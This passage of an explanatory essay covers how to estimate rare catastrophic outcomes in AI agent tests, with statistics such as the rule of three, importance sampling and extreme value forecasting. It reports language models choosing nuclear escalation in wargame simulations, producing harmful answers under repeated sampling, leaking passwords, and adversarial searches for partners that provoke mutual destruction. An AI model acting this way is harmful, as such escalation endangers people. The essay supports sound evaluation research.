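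Payne's figures show the same effect. The models used tactical nuclear weapons or something worse only 28 times before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of the tournament's roughly 650 choices, or 11%. Yet 95% of games included at least one such action. An average over turns would make nuclear use look fairly unusual even though it occurred in almost every game, so the episode is the more useful unit for comparison with other multi-agent tests.

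### Did the prompts cause the disasters?

One objection to these studies is that the researchers wrote the disasters into the prompts. All three strategic wars in Payne's simulations occurred in two scenarios. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In the other, they read that defeat would destroy their government and that they had to consider all options. We can't use the rate of strategic war under those instructions to predict the rate for a model that receives different ones.

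Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In Curvo and colleagues' simulated fishery, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents always collapsed in the first month. They survived every run when the prompt pointed out that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. They also survived every run when the story changed from catching fish to clearing rubbish from a shared house, although the mathematics was the same. Rehm found that a single sentence of framing could raise the share of agents who approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The pressure sentences in the nuclear benchmark had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

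Rivera and colleagues accept that their results depend on the prompts and call the study a proof of concept. Their world had eight simplified nations, and every action took effect immediately. They note that people in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious than the models were. But they expect anyone using a language model for military decisions to give it goals and a history, as they did, so testing models with such prompts is reasonable.

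The benchmark, by contrast, collects enough answers to show a 1.9% rate clearly, but nobody responds to the model's recommendations, so no dispute can develop over several turns. It also has no human answers for comparison. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, which suggests that the fixed list sometimes forced choices they would not otherwise have made.

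The model's temperature setting also matters. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. Piatti and colleagues set it to zero to make their results reproducible, so their models always picked the most likely word. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, as Rivera and colleagues did for most of their models. If a model would recommend a nuclear strike once in a hundred answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, repeating that prompt at zero would probably never produce that recommendation.

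## How many episodes does it take to rule out a rare catastrophe?

No number of clean episodes can rule out a catastrophe, but a clean test limits how often one can plausibly happen. If each episode is independent and has probability $p$ of a catastrophe, the chance that $n$ episodes contain none is $(1-p)^n$. This formula gives System B's 37% chance of passing a 100-episode test. A system that destroys itself once in 1,000 episodes would pass the same test 90% of the time.

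| Catastrophe rate | Chance of none in 100 episodes | In 1,000 | In 10,000 | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 29,956 |

After a clean test, the tester has the opposite problem: the result is known and the rate isn't. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

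$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in n episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability per episode is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 episodes without a catastrophe, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000. If one catastrophe occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 episodes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations.

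The approximation is good above about 30 trials. For smaller tests, the exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached strategic war in its 14 games in Payne's simulation, which gives the 19% bound already mentioned. That bound is slightly too low, because the 14 games count its game against itself twice. With 13 separate games, the bound is just under 21%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper bound in later decision calculations, as a cautious substitute for a best guess, may backfire. It recommends a Bayesian estimate that starts from whatever is already known about the event. There are several supposedly neutral starting points, and they can give different estimates. After 14 games without the event, two standard ones give average estimates of 6.3% and 3.3%.

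Measuring a rate takes far more episodes than bounding it, because the tester needs to see the event many times. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a robot failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, a tester would need about 2,800 trials on average to see one failure and about 280,000 to see 100. Even with 100 failures, the standard error would be about 10% of the rate.

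### Which episodes count?

These calculations assume that each episode is an independent sample of the situation the tester cares about. If the agents always choose their most likely action and the environment always starts the same way, all 30,000 episodes will be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

Episodes from a single training run all test the same policies. Thirty thousand episodes without a catastrophe put the rate for those agents below one in 10,000, but they are only one observation of the training method. If one run in five produces agents that ruin each other, a researcher who trains once has an 80% chance of testing a harmless group, no matter how many episodes the test includes. The same bound applies to training runs. Ten harmless runs show only that fewer than 26% of runs go wrong, and getting that figure below 5% takes 59 harmless runs.

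Differences between runs of the same method can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test would have indicated two different algorithms. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher who had done only the second run would have had good evidence for the wrong conclusion about the method.

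Running more episodes is therefore only sometimes the right remedy. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the variation in an agent's score that comes from training seeds, from test maps and from chance within the evaluation episodes. The first calls for more seeds, the second for more maps and the third for more evaluations.

In a multi-agent test, the choice of partners matters at least as much as the number of episodes. The threatener in the 80/20 game has a catastrophe rate of zero with its training partner and 2% with strangers, so no number of self-play episodes can bound the rate with strangers. Playing many episodes with each of a few strangers doesn't help much either. If 2% of possible partners refuse the demand, a tester who draws 50 partners and plays 600 episodes with each has a 36% chance of never meeting a refuser in 30,000 episodes. With a new partner every episode, that chance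 is only 0.2% after 300 episodes.

### Making the catastrophe more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes by testing dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then correcting for having done so. If $P(x)$ is the real probability of situation $x$, $Q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $c(x)$ is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c(x_i)$$

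Suppose one partner in 1,000 is stubborn, and a threatener carries out its threat against 80% of stubborn partners and nobody else. The true catastrophe rate is 0.08%, and an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes has a 45% chance of finding no catastrophes. If the tester instead makes half the partners stubborn, about 400 of the 1,000 episodes end in catastrophe. Each is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra stubborn partners. The estimate is 400 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.08%, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need over 800,000 episodes to be as precise.

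The tester has to know the true share of stubborn partners. If it is one in 100 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The test must also be able to produce every kind of catastrophe that can happen. If ordinary partners occasionally end up in a ruinous fight too, a test with only stubborn partners will miss those fights. In the half-and-half test, a single such fight would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, more than tripling it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. An estimate can look steady for a long time because the neglected kind of event hasn't come up yet.

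In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied the method to two reinforcement learning agents, each acting alone, one driving a simulated car and the other keeping a simulated human body upright. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the second agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test reasonably certain to include a fall would have needed more episodes than the training. It is hard to know which starting conditions are dangerous when there are hardly any failures to learn from, so the researchers used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were worse, to train a network to predict the chance of failure from a given start.

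To find a failure, the researchers drew many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They also used the predictor to choose the importance sampling distribution for estimating the failure rate.

| Median agent, number of episodes | Random testing | With the predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
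| Humanoid: find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Driving: estimate the rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

The ratios come from unrounded figures, and the estimates are within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The gains are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at one failure, while an estimate has to cover every way of failing in roughly the right proportions.

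The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That assumption is plausible for falling over, but I am wary of it for conflict.

In the commons game, agents fired at random early in training and learned to fight for apples only later, so a predictor trained on the early agents would have learned to predict accidents rather than disputes. Threats are even harder to predict this way, because an agent has to be fairly capable before it can make one.

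Uesato and colleagues' work is now eight years old, and most recent research on rare events concerns language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random input would make a very small model choose a particular next word, for words with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They let each method run the model 65,536 times and checked its estimates against the rates measured on over four billion random inputs. Importance sampling, which looked for inputs that trigger the word, did best. A second approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the word. It also beat random sampling. Because it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the word, it could in principle work where a search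 is hopeless, though it assumes that the distribution still holds far from anything observed. Wu and Hilton tested both approaches only on single words and on inputs whose words were drawn independently, a much simpler setting than a negotiation.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of whole harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the answers to correct for the change. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered once with its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

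Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of even rarer events, down to one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the altered model. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, 95% of repeated runs were off by a factor of up to about 16.

Long multi-agent episodes are difficult for all these methods because an episode's weight is the product of the corrections for every altered decision. If the altered agents are just 1% more likely than the real ones to take each action that occurs, the weight after 1,000 steps is about one in 21,000. Small differences between episodes then produce very large differences in weight, and a few episodes dominate the estimate. The tester can avoid this by altering only the starting conditions or the choice of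 partner, provided they know how often each condition or partner really occurs.

### Extrapolating from milder episodes

A tester who can't run enough episodes to see a catastrophe may be able to learn from near misses. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, describes how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict, from a test of a few hundred queries, how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be.

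One forecasting method uses each query's probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, which is informative even when every sampled answer is harmless. It converts $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then extends the line to rarer queries. With tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast of the highest probability among deployment queries was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the test and the deployment draw queries from the same distribution, and that the ten highest test scores already follow the same line as the scores of rarer queries.

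A similar calculation for conflict could use the highest level of escalation in each episode. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 episodes from 0 to 100, where 100 is mutual destruction. A hundred episodes reach 40, ten reach 60 and one reaches 80. Episodes become ten times rarer with every 20 points, so extending that trend to 100 predicts destruction once in 10,000 episodes. The tester can make this estimate with a thirtieth of the episodes that the rule of three would require.

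Now suppose a misread threat also takes the agents straight from 20 to 100 once in 2,000 episodes. The 1,000 test episodes have a 61% chance of containing no such jump. In that case the forecast would be the same as before, even though the true rate would be six times higher.

Payne's games contain jumps of this kind. The models usually climbed through intermediate levels, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes jumped from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war when a deadline was close. Before one of GPT-5.2's two accidental strategic wars, the level of its actions fell from 175 out of 1,000 on turn 17 to 80 on turn 18, so the crisis appeared to be easing. On turn 19 it chose 725, which the accident rule raised to strategic war. Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened a strategic strike but never went further, so extrapolating from its milder actions could easily produce the opposite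 error, predicting wars that it wouldn't start.

Besides the level of escalation, a gap in agents' value estimates (their predictions of future reward) might also warn of failure. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that whether such a gap accompanied failures depended on the game and on how the agents were set up. In one version of a zombie-fighting game, 223 of 261 failures (85%) came without a large gap at any step. In one version of a game about covering landmarks, only 18% did, though the gap usually appeared midway through the episode and not at the start. These agents shared a goal, so the figures are weak evidence of how often warnings precede a fight, but they show that a warning that works in one environment may not work in another.

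When agents sample their actions from learned probabilities, a tester can get a more direct signal by recording the highest probability that any agent gave to a destructive action, even in an episode where no agent took it. This measure is close to the probabilities that Jones and colleagues use. The tester still learns nothing about situations that the test never reached.

A tester who has a graded signal and a simulator can use multilevel splitting, which doesn't rely on extrapolating a straight line. It saves the episodes that reach a first level of escalation, restarts many copies from there, saves those that reach the next level, and so on. If one in ten gets past each of four stages, the probability of passing all four is one in 10,000, but the tester never has to wait for an event rarer than one in ten. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper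 Evaluation*, adapted this to the internal activity of small language models, partly because importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more, as they would be in an audit for catastrophes.

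### Training agents whose failures are easier to forecast

If a forecast is poor because of how a model's risks are distributed, developers can try to change the model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train a model to make the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

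They had found that the original forecasts could be badly wrong. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. One cause is that the test set can lack a rare kind of input. They built this problem into a reinforcement learning experiment in which an agent had to cross a grid to a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. On average, a test set of 96 grids contained 0.15 of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. The worst deployment results therefore usually came from a kind of grid that was missing from the test set used to make the forecast.

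On the grids, training with the new method cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, so the error itself fell nearly 4-fold. Training the agent to earn more did about as well, cutting the squared error 15-fold. The new method did better only when combined with a statistical correction to the forecasts, which brought the reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for training to earn more. Its advantage was much clearer in a language-model game about keeping a password secret, where it cut the squared error about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for training that only lowered the risk.

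A model can also become more predictable by becoming reliably dangerous. In a version of the password game without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block updates that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. With this restriction, the worst risks fell in both experiments.

Neither experiment involved a second agent with its own goals. In a conflict test, a rare kind of partner might take the place of the rare trap-filled grid, and developers could train for that partner only if they already had examples of it. The method also needs a graded risk score, so it doesn't solve the problem of destruction that comes without warning.

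### What can an adversarial partner show?

Searching for a partner that provokes mutual destruction is probably the quickest way to learn whether it can happen. The search has to reward destruction itself, because a partner trained to maximise its own return would tend to avoid outcomes where it also loses, and might find only profitable ways to exploit the agent.

A successful search proves that the catastrophe is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Suppose the search finds a partner with which 90% of episodes end in catastrophe. If one partner in 100,000 behaves like that, such partners add 0.0009 percentage points to the catastrophe rate. But if the agents will meet people who want to cause a catastrophe and can copy that partner, the rate could approach 90% whenever those people try. Evaluators need to estimate how common such partners are in the first situation, while in the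 second the worst case matters more than any average over past partners.

A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence because, as Jones and colleagues point out, optimisers can look in the wrong place or stop at a local optimum. One of the simpler searches that Uesato and colleagues tried replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. It found no failures for one agent, which had learned to handle those conditions but still fell in others.

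Testers can make a firmer claim about a fixed, named set of partners. Suppose an agent plays 600 episodes with each of 50 partners and none of the 30,000 episodes ends in catastrophe. The average catastrophe rate across the 50 is then below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The bound for the worst partner is weaker, at 0.5%, because one partner could have a rate that high while the other 49 had a rate of zero. Both bounds apply only to those partners, the versions of the agents tested and the starting conditions in the test, so they don't cover a new partner or one of the original 50 after it has learned something new.
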